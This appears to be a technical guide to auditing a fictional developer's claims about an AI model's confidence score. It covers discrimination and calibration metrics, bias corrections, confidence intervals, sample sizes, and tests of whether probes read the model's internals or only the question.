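The last column of the next table shows what happens if Norvale instead prints 0.5, the model's average accuracy, beside all ten answers.

| Measure | Part of the claim | Three scores | Constant score |
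|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Discrimination | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| ECE | Calibration, on average | 0.11 | 0 |
| Largest group error | Calibration, where it is worst | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | Discrimination and calibration together | 0.147 | 0.25 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless, because nobody can use it to identify which answers to doubt. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) makes the same point with a program that always reports a 50% chance of a dog for a set of pictures that are half dogs and half cats. A developer who publishes just a calibration figure may therefore have shown only that they know the model's average accuracy.

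AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the scores. If Norvale halved every score, AUROC would stay at 0.86, but ECE would rise to 0.255.

The largest group error is useful when a large error in one group matters more than the average error, but it can come from only a few answers, such as the three in the example.

The Brier score is harder to game because a good one requires both good ranking and good calibration. Kumar and colleagues note that it is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term, which shrinks as the confidence score better separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, the two terms are 0.017 and 0.130. But the Brier score also depends on how often the model is right, so an auditor should report it next to the Brier score of a constant confidence score on the same questions. The invented claim doesn't specify a Brier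 score, so here it serves only as a cross-check.

### Why raw ECE cannot be held against a tolerance

Norvale promises a calibration error of at most 0.05. Comparing the ECE from the test results directly with 0.05 could fail a model that meets this promise or pass one that doesn't.

A perfectly calibrated score, spread evenly from 0 to 1, will have a measured ECE of about 0.03 when tested on 1,000 questions in ten equal groups, although its true error is zero. In a group of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 0.5, the observed accuracy will miss 0.5 by about 0.04 on average, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of direction, so groups that come out too high don't cancel those that come out too low.

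This chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. It is about 0.016 with 4,000 questions and 0.05 with 400, which equals Norvale's whole tolerance. Dividing the 1,000 questions into 100 groups instead of ten raises it to about 0.10. Chance affects the largest group error more. With ten groups of 100, that error exceeds 0.05 in about nine out of ten tests, even when the score is perfect.

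Subtracting 0.03 from every result would not correct the inflation, because its size depends on the true error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the inflation grows as a model becomes better calibrated. If the score in the example were truly off by 0.05 in every group, its ECE would average about 0.055, so chance would add only 0.005.

Like pooling subjects, grouping by score can hide errors, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out within a group. Kumar and colleagues proved that grouping never makes the calibration error look larger than it is, and can make an error of at least 0.49 look like zero. Using 25,000 test images, they measured an image classifier's calibration error as about 0.02 with 15 groups and at least twice that with more groups.

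Norvale could avoid the second problem by rounding its scores to a fixed set of values, such as 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, before customers see them. Each displayed value then forms its own group, so grouping loses no information about the scores customers receive. If Norvale won't do this, the auditor should set the groups from the scores alone, before looking at any marks, and put equal numbers of questions in each.

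### Corrections for chance

One family of corrections estimates the inflation and subtracts it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the version that Kumar and colleagues proposed for ECE. The auditor treats each group's observed accuracy as the true accuracy, simulates many accuracies around it with the noise expected for a group of that size, and computes ECE each time. The average simulated ECE exceeds the observed ECE, and the auditor subtracts the difference from the observed ECE.

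This method removes only part of the inflation when the score is very good, because it treats the observed gaps as the true ones, and the observed gaps already contain noise. For the perfect score tested on 1,000 questions, it lowers the average ECE from about 0.032 to about 0.018.

A cleaner correction exists for the root-mean-square calibration error, in which the auditor squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose that a group has 100 answers scored 0.8, of which 75 are right. The squared gap is 0.05² = 0.0025. The auditor estimates how much of this comes from chance by adding up the squared differences between scores and outcomes and dividing by the square of the group size:

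> (75 × 0.2² + 25 × 0.8²) / 100² = 0.0019

That leaves 0.0006, whose square root is about 0.024, half the apparent gap. For a perfectly calibrated score, the corrected squares average exactly zero. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), individual results can be slightly negative, and tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, a corrected estimate with equally filled groups had less bias on perfectly calibrated models than every other method except one, which did badly in realistic cases.

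*V-ECE* (2026) uses one part of the data to learn a correction to the scores, then measures on the rest how much the correction helps. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so the method is better suited to refuting a claim than to supporting one.

The auditor also needs a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the auditor draws a new set of the same size from the tested questions, with repeats allowed, computes the measure, and does this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well for AUROC but not for raw ECE, because each redrawn set contains the original noise plus its own. In the example of the perfect score, the redrawn ECEs would average about 0.045.

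For calibration, it is safer to use an interval made for the corrected root-mean-square error, such as the one in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024). The root-mean-square error is never smaller than ECE for the same groups, so if the whole interval lies below 0.05, Norvale's ECE also meets the tolerance. A root-mean-square error above 0.05 does not refute the claim, because ECE could still be below 0.05. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated score would pass this check about three times in ten with 1,000 questions and nine times in ten with 2,000.

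### How many answers each group needs

To estimate a group's accuracy p within a margin d at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about this many independent answers:

> n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 answers. With the same margin, an accuracy of 0.5 requires 385 answers and an accuracy of 0.95 requires 73. For an accuracy of 0.8, halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples the number to 984.

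Ten groups at 0.8 would need 2,460 answers, or 246 each, and this only makes the estimates reasonably precise. With 246 answers, the interval for a group scored 0.8 extends about 0.05 on either side of the observed accuracy, so it fits within a tolerance of 0.05 only if that accuracy is almost exactly 0.8. A perfectly calibrated group needs about 830 answers to have a 90% chance of passing. An auditor who can't collect that many should set the tolerance for the average error and use the individual groups to look for serious faults.

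Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer. They use prediction models to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of getting worse in hospital, and they test each model on patients whose data weren't used to develop it, which they call external validation. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show how unreliable small validation studies can be. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies.

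A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who did not, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, since precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. A test set that is large enough to measure ranking can be much too small to measure calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models* shows this with a model for diagnosing blood clots. With 100 cases, the interval for AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.09 wide on average, while the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. The slope should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. With 200 cases, its interval was still 0.33 wide.

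### Testing for perfect calibration

Statisticians have also treated calibration as a yes-or-no question. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, test whether a score is perfectly calibrated or has a calibration error of at least some size ε. Their test uses the corrected squared gaps described above, in four steps:

1. Sort the answers into groups by score and add up the corrected squared gaps, weighted by group size.
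2. Simulate the same sum for a perfect score, by drawing artificial outcomes that are right exactly as often as the scores predict. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 simulations.
3. Report miscalibration if the real sum is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones.
4. Repeat this with 2, 4, 8 and more groups, with a stricter limit each time to allow for the number of attempts. One positive result is enough to reject perfect calibration.

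The test groups the scores several times, using a different number of groups each time, so that it can find both broad errors and errors confined to a narrow range of scores. The smallest error it can reliably detect depends on how smoothly the error changes along the scale. If the error changes at a limited rate, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of questions. To detect an error half as large, the auditor needs about 5.7 times as many questions. Lee and colleagues proved that no test can improve on this rate.

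They also proved that an assumption of this kind is necessary. If the error can switch between too high and too low with arbitrarily small changes in the score, no finite number of questions is enough to distinguish a score with no error from one with an error of 0.1. This is another reason to display only a fixed set of values.

In their results on image classifiers, raw ECE alone did not predict which models passed the test. On 8,000 images from the CIFAR-10 collection, a model with a raw ECE of 1.13% passed, while another with 0.62% failed. On 40,000 images from the larger ImageNet collection, a model with 0.63% failed.

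All three would probably fall well within Norvale's 5% tolerance. The test rejected two of them because it checks for good evidence of any error at all, and every model trained on finite data has some error. Almost every score therefore fails if the test includes enough questions. A developer who wanted to pass would prefer the smallest possible test set, since almost every score passes when there are too few questions to provide evidence either way.

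Lee and colleagues write that passing the test doesn't show that a score is perfectly calibrated, and they extend the test to allow a small error. But the allowed error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so it can't represent a fixed tolerance of 0.05.

### Testing for calibration within a tolerance

*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) uses two thresholds for calibration error. The test must answer "yes" if the error is at most ε₂ and "no" if it is at least the larger threshold, ε₁. Either answer is acceptable if the error is between them. The gap is needed because the required number of questions grows without limit as the thresholds get closer together.

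They also use a different measure of error, the lower distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose that half of the answers have a score of 0.499 and are all wrong, while the other half have a score of 0.501 and are all right. If each distinct score is its own group, ECE is 0.499. The distance is only 0.001, because moving every score to 0.5 makes them match the overall accuracy. The distance better reflects what a user would see if the scores were rounded to the nearest percent, which is "50%" beside every answer, with half of the answers right.

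The number of questions the test needs grows in proportion to 1 / (ε₁ − ε₂)², where ε₁ is the upper threshold and ε₂ the lower. If the auditor keeps the upper threshold at 0.05 and raises the lower one from 0.02 to 0.04, the difference falls from 0.03 to 0.01 and the test needs nine times as many questions. For two measures related to ECE, Hu and colleagues proved that even the easier test of perfect calibration needs at least about ε^(−2.5) questions, so halving ε multiplies that minimum by about 5.7 instead of four. An auditor cannot work out how many questions to write from these growth rates alone.

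In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues generated scores that were all 0.01 too low and looked for the smallest threshold at which most of 100 tests returned "yes". With 65 answers, that threshold was 0.03 for the distance and 0.1 for a smoothed version of ECE. The threshold for the distance fell to 0.01 with 129 answers, but the one for smoothed ECE was still 0.03 with 2,049 answers. The standard software they used for the distance became unreliable above about 500 answers. Their fastest new method handles far more, but it computes a related measure and works only if the upper threshold, ε₁, is more than four times the lower one, ε₂. If ε₁ is 0.05, ε₂ must be below 0.0125.

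An auditor can't replace ECE with this distance after the developer has promised a figure for ECE. But if every displayed value is its own group, the distance is never larger than ECE, so a distance clearly above 0.05 would refute Norvale's claim. A distance below 0.05 would not support the claim, because ECE could still be above 0.05.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The idea of a middle zone carries over to every measure in the claim. The auditor computes a 95% confidence interval, after correcting for grading errors, and applies a rule with three outcomes:

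- The claim passes if the whole interval meets the tolerance.
- It fails if the whole interval misses the tolerance.
- Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

For AUROC, the standard formula for the width of the interval is named after James Hanley and Barbara McNeil. Write A for the observed AUROC, R for the number of right answers and W for the number of wrong ones:

> Q₁ = A / (2 − A)
>
> Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)
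>
> SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W)

SE is the standard error, and the interval runs from A − 1.96 × SE to A + 1.96 × SE. Q₁ estimates how often two random right answers both outrank the same wrong one, and Q₂ estimates how often one right answer outranks two wrong ones.

If the auditor observes an AUROC of 0.82 from 500 right and 500 wrong answers, Q₁ is 0.695, Q₂ is 0.739 and SE is 0.0134. The table compares this with other results, all judged against Norvale's promise of at least 0.80.

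| Observed AUROC | Right answers | Wrong answers | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 500 | 500 | 0.794 to 0.846 | Inconclusive |
| 0.82 | 900 | 100 | 0.786 to 0.854 | Inconclusive |
| 0.82 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.8015 to 0.8385 | Pass, narrowly |
| 0.77 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.749 to 0.791 | Fail |

The formula assumes independent, unweighted answers. If the auditor has weighted the strata to match customers' questions, a bootstrap within each stratum is the better method.

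When a score is close to the passing mark, chance also affects whether it passes. A score with a true AUROC of 0.82 passes a test with 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers only about 56% of the time. The next table shows how many answers the test would need to give Norvale's score a 90% chance of passing.

| True AUROC | Right answers needed, and as many wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 340 |
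| 0.82 | about 2,400 |
| 0.81 | about 10,000 |
| 0.80 | no number is enough |

A developer whose score only just meets its promise will therefore almost always get an inconclusive result. The developer can avoid this by promising slightly less than its own tests found. Likewise, the rule does not fail a score for narrowly missing the promise in a small sample.

Adding questions after an inconclusive result until the interval clears the tolerance raises the chance of a false pass, so the auditor has to plan any repeated looks in advance. With two planned looks, each can use a 97.5% interval instead of a 95% one. Suppose the first 1,000 answers are inconclusive and the auditor then uses the second sealed half of the questions. If AUROC over all 2,000 answers is 0.82, the 97.5% interval runs from 0.799 to 0.841, and the result is still inconclusive. An auditor who expects a close result should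 use all the questions at once, which allows the narrower 95% interval.

### The lead over a question-only predictor

Norvale also promises an AUROC at least 0.05 higher than that of a question-only predictor. The auditor should test this difference directly, with both predictors scoring the same questions. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information, because a set of questions that happens to be easy to rank tends to raise both AUROCs.

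Write r for the correlation between the errors in the two estimates. The standard error of the difference is then:

> SE_difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose Norvale's score reaches 0.82 and the question-only predictor reaches 0.75, on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers. If the auditor ignores the correlation between the two, the interval for the lead of 0.07 runs from 0.042 to 0.098, and the result is inconclusive. If the auditor accounts for a correlation of 0.6, the interval narrows to between 0.052 and 0.088, and the claim passes.

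The auditor does not need to know r in advance. In each bootstrap round, the auditor draws one set of questions, computes both AUROCs on that set and records the difference. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both predictors must be final before this starts, because the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, not the randomness in training.

### Repeated and related questions

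When the claim concerns a success rate, the auditor may sample several answers to each question. Ten answers to each of 200 questions give 2,000 results, but these contain less information than single answers to 2,000 questions would, because a model that answers a question correctly once will tend to do so all ten times.

The usual adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between the marks of two answers to the same question. Suppose a group of questions has a score of 0.8, and the model always answers half of them correctly and answers the other half correctly 60% of the time. Then ρ is 0.25, and ten answers per question give a divisor of 3.25. To match 246 independent answers, the auditor needs about 800 answers, or 80 questions with ten answers each.

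That can be a good trade, because writing and verifying 166 more questions probably costs more than running the model another 554 times. But the bootstrap has to draw whole questions with all their answers. If it draws answers individually, the intervals will be much too narrow, and inconclusive results will turn into false passes or failures. For the same reason, the auditor should treat questions about one event or from one source document as a single unit.

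### Testing many strata

An auditor who tests 20 strata separately is more likely to reject a true claim by chance. If every stratum is exactly at the tolerance, the claim is true, but each still has a 2.5% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is about 40%.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of strata, as Lee and colleagues did for their different numbers of groups. With 20 strata, this gives 99.75% confidence intervals, which are about 1.5 times as wide as 95% intervals. To keep the original width, each stratum would need about 2.4 times as many questions.

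If the claim passes only when every stratum does, an auditor can use ordinary 95% intervals to pass it and needs the wider, corrected intervals only to fail it. When one stratum truly misses the tolerance, the claim can pass only if that stratum passes by luck, and the chance of this is at most 2.5% however many other strata there are. The same reasoning applies to the three thresholds in Norvale's claim.

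Small strata will still usually be inconclusive. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers and an observed AUROC of 0.82, the ordinary interval extends almost 0.06 on either side. Only a few strata should therefore have to pass, and the auditor can report the others without a verdict.

### Who sets the tolerance, and on what grounds

No statistical method can decide how much error is acceptable. There are three reasonable sources for that number, and they can disagree.

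One basis for an error tolerance is the cost of acting on a wrong score. Suppose that a wrong answer costs a customer $10 and that sending a question to a stronger model costs $2. The customer should send the question on when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 20%, or a score below 0.80. If answers scored 0.80 are right only 75% of the time, not sending these questions on costs an average of $2.50 each instead of $2. The extra cost per question is at most the calibration error times the cost of a wrong answer, here 0.05 × $10 = $0.50.

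A customer can calculate the tolerance from the largest loss it will accept. If both costs are a hundred times higher, the same error loses up to $50 per question, and limiting the loss to 50 cents would require a tolerance of 0.0005. To check that tolerance near a score of 0.80, an auditor would need about 2.5 million answers in that group alone. Such a customer should not rely on the score to decide which answers to trust. Errors near the customer's threshold matter most, and the ECE can be 0.03 even when the group at 0.80 is off by 0.15. A tolerance based on cost should therefore apply to that group as well as to the average.

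This approach requires someone who knows the consequences of errors. Riley and colleagues advise researchers to set risk thresholds for medical decisions in discussion with clinical experts and patient groups. For a confidence score, the equivalent people are the customers who will act on it and, where mistakes affect other people, a representative of those people.

The developer's own figure is the easiest tolerance to defend. Norvale promised 0.05, so it has little reason to object if the auditor holds it to that. But a developer that expects an audit can promise very little, such as an AUROC of at least 0.60, which would be easy to reach and of little use to most customers. If the score meets such a low target, the auditor should report that the claim is true, and also whether the score is good enough for the use the developer advertises.

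The third source is practice in clinical validation, but it is of limited use here because Riley and colleagues recommend choosing how narrow the confidence intervals should be, not which results count as a pass. In their example, a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse, they aimed for an AUROC interval 0.1 wide. For the ratio of observed to expected cases, they aimed for an interval 0.22 wide, which corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in the overall risk. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* gives the required sample sizes as 347 patients for AUROC, 423 for the ratio and 949 for the calibration slope, so the study needs at least 949. *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* similarly set interval widths of 0.1 for the ratio and 0.2 for the slope.

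These widths would be too large for the invented claim. An AUROC interval 0.1 wide extends 0.05 on either side, so an observed 0.82 would be inconclusive. An auditor can still follow the order of work used in medicine. Riley and colleagues start from the developers' reported performance, after removing any known optimism. They suggest repeating the calculation with AUROCs 0.05 higher and lower, and use the largest sample size that any of the measures requires.

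The written terms of the test should give the tolerance and the reason for choosing it. The tolerance should be large enough that an affordable test can detect an error of that size, and larger than the error that remains in the marks after correction. Cryptographic proofs of calibration also need a tolerance, so the choice can't be left to the software. For Norvale, a sensible minimum would be 2,000 questions, split about evenly between right and wrong answers. About 4,800 would be better if AUROC is near 0.82 in the developer's own tests.

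## Checking that the score reflects the model and not only the question

A score can pass every test of discrimination and calibration even if it reflects only how hard, obscure or long a question is, which a careful reader could also judge.

Suppose half the test questions are about a topic the invented Norvale-2 gets right 90% of the time, and half are about one it gets right 50% of the time. A score that detects the topic and outputs 0.9 or 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.74. A customer deciding which answers to check loses nothing by using it. But Norvale's claim that the score originates inside the model would be false, because a list of topics with past success rates would produce the same numbers. The difference would matter when customers asked about a topic that isn't on the list, or about an easy fact that this particular model gets wrong.

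### A rival that reads only the question

To compare the score with a predictor that uses only the question, an auditor needs the displayed scores and enough graded answers to train the predictor. The result depends heavily on how good that predictor is.

Several recent papers argue that much of probes' success comes from shortcuts in the questions. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million weights, too small to hold many facts, to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions. The encoder benefited because some topics were easier than others, guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, and some answer keys were incomplete. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct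 answers count as wrong, and a predictor can learn which kinds of question have such keys.

Seo and colleagues then tested on questions from subject areas absent from the training questions. On ParaRel, a set of simple facts, this lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.888 to 0.703 and the encoder's from 0.826 to 0.576. The probe's lead doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128, even though its ranking got much worse. On questions that call for a longer explanation, the lead shrank from 0.153 to 0.067.

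New domains therefore make it easier to see what the activations add, but they are a poor basis for judging the promised AUROC of 0.80. They also put the question-only predictor at a disadvantage, as in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. An auditor should make the comparison both within the stated domain and on new topics, but base the verdict on the stated domain. Both comparisons need careful grading because, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), rough rules for marking answers can create a probe signal that persists even when tested on other data.

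A predictor can also use dates as a shortcut. If a test set mixes easy older facts with events after the end of training, the predictor can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) removes this shortcut by adding obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and by testing the probe on older facts alone. The paper counts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that the probe beats the strongest predictor based on features of the prompt, such as year, length and keywords. According to the paper, this comparison is the control that probing studies most often omit.

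A large language model can also serve as the question-only predictor. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while those of Qwen 2.5 72B, trained to predict Llama's correctness in the same way, were right 78.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special information about their own correctness. These two figures are weak evidence for that, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

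An auditor should train several kinds of predictor, choose the best one on separate questions, and commit to it before running the sealed test. Choosing afterwards would favour whichever predictor happened to do well on the test questions.

### Two models that know different things

If a score reflects a particular model, it should track that model's own errors. An auditor can check this by giving the same questions to a second, openly available model and training a probe on the second model's activations to predict whether Norvale-2 will be right. The probe is still a question-only predictor, because it uses none of Norvale-2's activations.

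Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues ran this test on four open models in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). For each model, they compared a probe on its own activations with the best probe on another model's activations. The table shows how far the model's own probe led in AUROC at the best layer. A negative number means the other model's activations worked better.

| Model whose success the probes predict | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, only where the two models disagree | Competition mathematics, all questions | Competition mathematics, only where the two models disagree |
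|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.031 | 0.081 | −0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | 0.030 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.005 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.001 | 0.012 | −0.016 | 0.001 |

On the full question sets, a model's own activations predict its success hardly any better than another model's activations do. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the model's own activations do have an advantage, but that agreement between models hides it. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether the second model will succeed usually predicts the first model's success as well. They therefore looked separately at the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. For factual questions in this group, the model's own activations had a small but fairly consistent advantage, which grew in the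 deeper layers. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on a set of school problems the other models' activations were clearly better for three of the four models.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that probes only read the question, but the effect is small. The published figures imply that on trivia questions where the models disagreed, a model's own probe reached an AUROC of only about 0.53 to 0.61. Using only these questions also favours the model's own probe, because the first model is wrong whenever the second is right. Any sign in the second model's activations that it will answer correctly is therefore misleading about the first. The test can show that a probe reads something specific to one model, but it exaggerates how much a customer gains from that.

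A similar test on models that process images found even less evidence that the score reflects the model itself. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that probes could predict how well one model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, would perform under different image conditions. The partial correlation was 0.44 when the probes used the model's own activations, and 0.35 and 0.33 when they used those of two other models. The interval for the difference between 0.44 and 0.35 ran from −0.11 to 0.28.

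If Norvale-2 behaved like any of the four models on trivia, its lead over a probe on another model would be at most about 0.03, less than the 0.05 promised in the invented claim. It could easily pass against the small text encoder, so the written terms have to say which predictors the auditor may use. If a probe on a second language model can match the score, the score doesn't depend on Norvale-2's internals in any way that helps a customer, even if, as a developer might object, the second model draws on factual knowledge as well as the question.

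The comparison on disagreements needs a large test. If the models disagree on 400 of 2,000 questions and each is right on half of those 400, an AUROC of 0.55 has an interval from 0.49 to 0.61, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. A second model with different training data, such as one developed mainly for another language, should disagree with Norvale-2 more often and make the test more informative.

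### Right answers or consistent answers

A score can depend on the model without detecting its errors. It may instead detect whether the model would keep giving the same answer.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They also measured how concentrated the model's answers were:

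> consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and log M when every option is equally likely. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, its consistency is 0.79 whether the favoured option is right or wrong. Its accuracy, however, is 0.94 if that option is right and 0.02 if it is wrong.

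Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that Yax and colleagues had held back. But on the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more closely with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, where the held-back questions were very similar to the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency.

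Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its track record on familiar topics much as an outside observer would. Accurate confidence on questions near the training data is therefore weak evidence that the confidence comes from inside the model, because a predictor that sees only the question can learn the same track record. They compare consistency, which is available for any question, to a first-person signal. But their main experiments don't include such a predictor, so general difficulty could explain part of what carried over to new topics.

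The models were small and compressed, and they answered without reasoning. Yax and colleagues trained extra weights inside each network along with the probe, and the adapted copy could no longer answer questions. A product built this way would display a score from a modified copy of the model, so an auditor should ask whether training the probe changed any weights.

Errors that a model makes every time are a practical problem. Suppose Norvale-2 gives the same answer in all ten attempts on 1,400 of 2,000 questions, and 1,330 of those 1,400 answers are right. On the other 600 questions, its first answer is right 240 times. A score of 0.95 for the consistent group and 0.40 for the rest would be perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC would be 0.84, well above what Norvale promised. Yet 70 wrong answers would have a score of 0.95, and a customer who asked one of those questions again would get the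 same wrong answer.

An auditor can find such cases by asking each question repeatedly, selecting the questions that always get the same answer, and computing AUROC within that group. Selecting by consistency doesn't use the answer key, so it doesn't distort calibration the way selecting wrong answers does. An AUROC near 0.5 here would not refute Norvale's claim, but it would contradict any advertisement that the model can tell when it is about to be wrong.

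The auditor can also use consistency over repeated answers as a black-box score to compare with the probe. If the probe is only slightly better, as Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found for deception probes, its main advantage is that it needs no extra answers.

### Removing the effect of length

Question length is easy to measure and often related to difficulty. An auditor who has only the displayed scores can group questions of similar length and compute AUROC within each group, while one who has the activations can remove length information from the probe's input.

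Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran this check on Qwen3-4B with 444 programming tasks. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 178 of them. A linear probe on 2,560 activations at the last prompt token predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test tasks. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

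For each of the 2,560 activations, Di Cicco used only the training tasks to fit a straight line predicting its value from prompt length. He then subtracted the predicted values from the activations for both training and test tasks and trained the probe on what was left. AUROC fell only to 0.842, so most of the signal is not a linear effect of length. The activations could still depend on length nonlinearly, but more flexible predictors based on length did no better than 0.657, so this is a minor concern.

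Task difficulty is a larger problem. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not test the probe within each tier or against a predictor that read the text of the task. Mixing the tiers may have raised the AUROC, as it did in David's study. Di Cicco also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which programs will exceed that limit. The reported margin of 0.008 reflects only the choice of split. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a margin of about 0.035 for a sample of 444 tasks.

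The study therefore rules out one simple explanation for one small model. Subtracting known features cannot rule out an unmeasured feature, so the comparison with a strong question-only predictor should carry more weight.

### Training the probe on arbitrary labels

A flexible probe may learn a pattern that has little to do with what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They added a control task in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

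A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real labels was therefore much weaker evidence about the activations.

Random labels used to check a confidence score need some structure that carries over to the test, because no probe can predict a separate random label for each new question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) builds two such controls for probes that predict success from activations at different positions in written reasoning. One gives every position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but makes the individual outcomes random. The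 real probes' average AUROC was higher than the second control's by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

An auditor can also shuffle the labels within each topic instead of within each position. In the example of two topics with success rates of 90% and 50%, a probe trained on these shuffled labels should reach about 0.74 on new questions, since it can still learn which topic is easier. If the real probe reaches 0.83, only the remaining 0.09 comes from distinguishing between questions within a topic.

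Researchers have criticised the original method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels for words create an unnatural task whose best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model, so the result depends on the activations as well as the probe. An auditor should use control tasks to choose a suitable probe and to detect reliance on topics, but still needs the comparison with a question-only predictor because a question contains other information besides its topic.

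### Changing the activations

All of these tests observe the model. An auditor who can run it can also change its activations during prefill and see whether its behaviour changes, a method called activation steering.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B hard factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They computed the difference between the two groups' average activations and added a small multiple of it to the activations at the last token of new prompts. The model abstained less often when they pushed the activations towards high confidence and more often when they pushed them towards low confidence.

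Part of this effect may come from how they chose the direction. They ranked questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction probably also contains a tendency to choose or avoid the fifth option. They attributed most of the effect to confidence shifting between the options rather than to a change in the rule for abstaining. In a separate experiment without steering, abstention was about ten times as strongly related to confidence as to alternatives such as features of the question's text.

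Confidence that affects behaviour can still be inaccurate. In the same study, the confidence models stated in words helped predict when they would abstain, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated the part of the stated-confidence direction in Gemma 4 31B that was unrelated to token probabilities. Pushing the model along this part towards low stated confidence also made it abstain more.

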